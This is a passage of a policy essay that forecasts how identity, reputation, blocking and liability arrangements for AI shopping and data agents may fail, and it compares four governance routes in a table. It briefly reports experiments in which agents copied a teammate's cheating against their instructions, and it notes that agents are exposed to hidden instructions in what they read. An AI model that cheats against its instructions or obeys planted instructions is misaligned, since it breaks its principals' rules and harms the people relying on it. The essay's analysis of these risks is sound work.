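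Investigators could test this prediction on a sample of disputed orders that each passed through at least three companies. The prediction would be wrong if ordinary business records were enough to identify who exceeded their authority in, for instance, 95% of cases.

### Cheap reputations will be gamed

Dishonest sellers will buy praise if it costs less than the extra sales it brings. They can also drop a name with a bad reputation and take a new one, as spammers do with domains. *AI Identity* explains why this is easier for agents, which have nothing comparable to the single, hard-to-clone body that a person's identity rests on.

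The ERC-8004 registries provide direct evidence. A rating there typically costs a few cents or less, and Xiong and colleagues found signs of large-scale fake reviewing.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes a system that might do better. It would replace the single score with signed credentials, each for a particular kind of work, and agents that have earned little trust would face spending caps and human oversight. For example, a recognised shipping body might issue a data seller a credential for port records, while a newcomer could sell only small files.

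Limits on order size don't help if a cheat can raise them cheaply. Suppose a marketplace limits new sellers to $5 orders and raises the limit to $500 after 20 good ratings. At the median price on Base, 20 ratings cost 5.4 cents. Even if the marketplace accepts ratings only from paying customers and keeps 10% of each sale, a seller can buy from itself 20 times and lose $10 in fees before it steals $500. To deter this, reaching a limit has to cost a cheat at least as much as it could steal at that limit.

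The prediction applies only where reputations cost little to acquire, so an honest market where they are expensive wouldn't refute it. An open registry with free names and cheap ratings would refute it if its scores still predicted which sellers delivered good files after large sums had come to depend on those scores.

### Shared blocking will hurt innocent parties

Sites that use a shared blocklist receive less abuse, while the people it wrongly blocks are often not their customers. This let ORBS list its critics without losing its subscribers. Agents could make the problem worse because thousands of people may use the same agent. If 100 of a platform's 100,000 customers are abusive and a list blocks the whole platform, it shuts out 999 honest customers for each abuser.

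So far, individual sites seem to do most of the blocking. But many sites buy their filters from the same few vendors, so one vendor's mistake can have much the same effect as a bad listing. *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) reports that sites can mistake an agent for a scraper, a program that copies their content. ClawBeat reports that checks meant to confirm that a visitor is human have caused problems for agents even at Walmart, which works with Meta.

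Cloudflare now offers sites a "Hashed User ID" that represents one account behind a shared agent. Rijo reports that a site can use it to block that account while still serving the agent's other users. This relies on the operator to label its users honestly, and an abuser may be able to open another account. The ID could also create a problem Flanagan fears, in which information exchanged to establish trust in an agent lets services connect one person's activities. If every site received the same code for a user, the sites could compare what that user did.

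An independent audit could refute this prediction by finding that a widely used list or filter rarely blocked honest users and that its errors were corrected quickly.

### Where agents differ from email

A few developers can change many agents at once. Persuading administrators to close their open relays took years, whereas AI Village stopped its agents from emailing strangers by editing their instructions. Meta could make Muse identify itself everywhere in the same way. This control weakens the prediction that identity checks will come only after costly abuse, because developers could add credentials quickly if shops offered something in return. It strengthens the prediction about gatekeepers, because developers become gatekeepers themselves. It also means more innocent people suffer when a shop blocks a popular agent. Developers' control doesn't stop a cheat who runs an open-source agent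 on his own computer.

Before ordering, agents can also read rules written in ordinary language, such as a shop's conditions or a seller's refund policy, whereas no mail server could have read RIPE's code of practice. Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to tell named bots which pages to avoid, but *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) explains that Muse had no bot name that Amazon could list in the file. Amazon relied on its conditions of use instead. Agents may also be able to translate between incompatible formats, which would make rival specifications less harmful.

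The other predictions hardly change, because an agent that has read a rule may still break it. In Vaid's experiments, many agents copied a teammate's cheating even though their instructions prohibited it. Meta also understood what Amazon wanted but refused. Reading also exposes agents to hidden instructions, so abuse may start causing losses sooner.

Payments leave records that free email never did. A marketplace can accept ratings only from paying customers, and an investigator can trace payments when the delegation records are missing. These records weaken the predictions that reputations will be gamed and responsibility lost, but much less when a payment leads only to an anonymous wallet. *Cloudflare's new plan for AI agents* (Gupta, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, as saying that agents need "a face" online. Yet identity is optional for users of the agent wallets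 Cloudflare announced in August, according to *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* (Manic, 2026).

Payments may also bring identity checks sooner than they came in email, though perhaps still after losses have occurred. A spam message took only a few seconds of each recipient's time, which people tolerated for years, but a bank has to respond when money goes missing.

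Agent traffic is also growing quickly. DeveloperZine's *AIエージェント向けのWebと実行環境は、人間向けと何が違うのか* (2026), a Japanese report on a Cloudflare briefing, says that it grew by about 1,700% in a year. This growth favours whoever releases a specification first, and it gives abusers more time before the rules catch up. Web Bot Auth, for example, has no way to cancel a stolen key immediately. The operator can delete the key from its published list, but each site may trust the key until it next refreshes its copy of the list. If a site refreshes its copy once a day, a thief who sends one request a second could send up to 86,400 requests before the next refresh.

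Speed can help defenders too. Amazon blocked Muse within weeks of its release, while Google didn't require DMARC until twelve years after it was published. But blocking quickly leaves less time to notice that the block will hurt the wrong people.

### Whether old cases can support a forecast

A sceptic could object that these predictions start from a few cases whose outcomes were already well known. Anyone who looks for standards whose adoption waited for a gatekeeper will find some. Suppose that gatekeepers make no difference, and that each of ten standards independently has an even chance of looking as if they did. The chance that at least three look that way is nearly 95%, so three examples prove very little if the person making the argument chose them. The email cases also overlap, since the same few companies appear in many of them.

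One reply is that researchers can check each mechanism separately. This works very well for reputations that are easy to obtain. Douceur's argument about false identities doesn't depend on the history of email, and Xiong and colleagues found what it predicts in a new system. Separate checks also help with rival specifications, because Farrell and Saloner's model explains why companies release designs early, and Simcoe found that commercial interest slowed the IETF's work on standards.

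The evidence is less convincing for gatekeepers. The threshold model's arithmetic is sound, but RPKI spread without anyone refusing unsigned routes, so other forces can clearly be enough to drive adoption. The prediction about shared blocking has the least support, because it relies on email blocklists and on bot filters that catch agents by accident.

Several mechanisms operate at once, so even a well-tested one is a much better basis for forecasting direction than timing or size. These predictions can be tested only against later events, because anyone making them now already knows what happened in 2025 and 2026.

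### Four routes and what they would change

Supporters of gatekeeper rules argue that sites can't refuse agents indefinitely. Cloudflare argues that a site could once block intermediaries and ask users to switch them off, but won't be able to once most visits come through agents. It wants users and sites to keep the same relationship and duties whether or not an agent stands between them. *The Internet has a second audience* (Cloudflare, 2026) reports that more than half the traffic to sites on the company's network is already automated. Cloudflare offers site owners tools to see who is visiting, decide who gets in and charge for access. A company in this position can act quickly and see abuse across many sites, but it also profits from deciding who gets through. Cloudflare says it will take its ideas to standards bodies through a new coalition, though Rijo notes that it hasn't named the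 members.

The case for open standards is that decisions about who may act online affect everyone. Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026), in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, want a new layer of the internet that protects people's control over what software does for them. They call for the communities that govern the internet and AI to work together. Flanagan adds that settling liability, stopping attacks and serving agents efficiently may require very different information, and that some purposes may not require identifying the agent. Participants in an open process are more likely to notice this than a company that sells identification. But the process is slow, and nobody has to use the resulting standards.

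Supporters of public registries want trust that doesn't depend on a central company. *The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that nobody can meaningfully shame, fine or imprison an agent, so enforcement has to come from cryptographic identities and smart contracts. This overlooks the agent's principal, whom a court can fine. Kroehl, whose argument is narrower, cites a marketplace where 69,000 bots made 165 million transactions with no shared trust layer, and proposes that whoever controls admission should publish enough evidence for anyone to recompute each decision. That rule might have exposed Alan Brown when he listed servers without evidence, but it wouldn't make false ratings any harder to submit.

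Law can bind people who would never volunteer. Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent, because somebody has to bear the loss when it overspends. Law can also restrain gatekeepers. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports that when the appeals court lifted the ban on Perplexity's assistant, it said the ban "would impair consumer choice". According to Rijo, the court also rejected Amazon's claim under California's computer-crime law, which it read as covering only a person who causes unauthorized access. But lawsuits are slow, don't reach across borders and cost far more than a $40 file.

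The table gives the likely effect of each route on each failure.

| Failure | Gatekeeper rules | Open standards | Public registries | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks come late, and abusers pass them | Earlier checks, but abusers still pass | Little change until someone requires them | Worse if anyone can register | Late, but passing helps less if the owner must pay |
| Gatekeepers control small participants | Worse | Better if one credential works everywhere | Better, since anyone can join | Better if courts limit unfair exclusion |
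| Rival specifications spread | Fewer within a network, more between networks | Fewer, but slowly | Worse if registries don't share records | Fewer if a law requires one, which may be a poor one |
| Responsibility gets lost | Better if operators must name their customers | Better if every service keeps records | Little change, since a wallet may not lead to a person | Better for large losses |
| Cheap reputations get gamed | Better, since a gatekeeper can see private complaints | Little change | Worse | Little change for small orders |
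| Shared blocking hurts innocent parties | Worse | Better if sites can single out one user | Worse if false reports are permanent | Better, but appeals are slow |

The routes can be combined. A gatekeeper could require an open credential instead of its own, which would bring quick adoption without making small operators apply to every large company separately. Courts or regulators could hear appeals from operators it refused. Gmail has required an open credential, DMARC, but senders whose mail lands in the spam folder still have little chance of appeal.

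All four routes have trouble with an agent that looks like an ordinary customer. For this case, Loosemore recommends limits on the action itself: a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the customer before anything unusual, a receipt, and a way to undo the result. A shop can apply these to everyone without knowing whether a person or an agent placed the order. The freight company still would not know whether its arrival times were genuine, but a $40 cap and a week to return the file would limit its losses.
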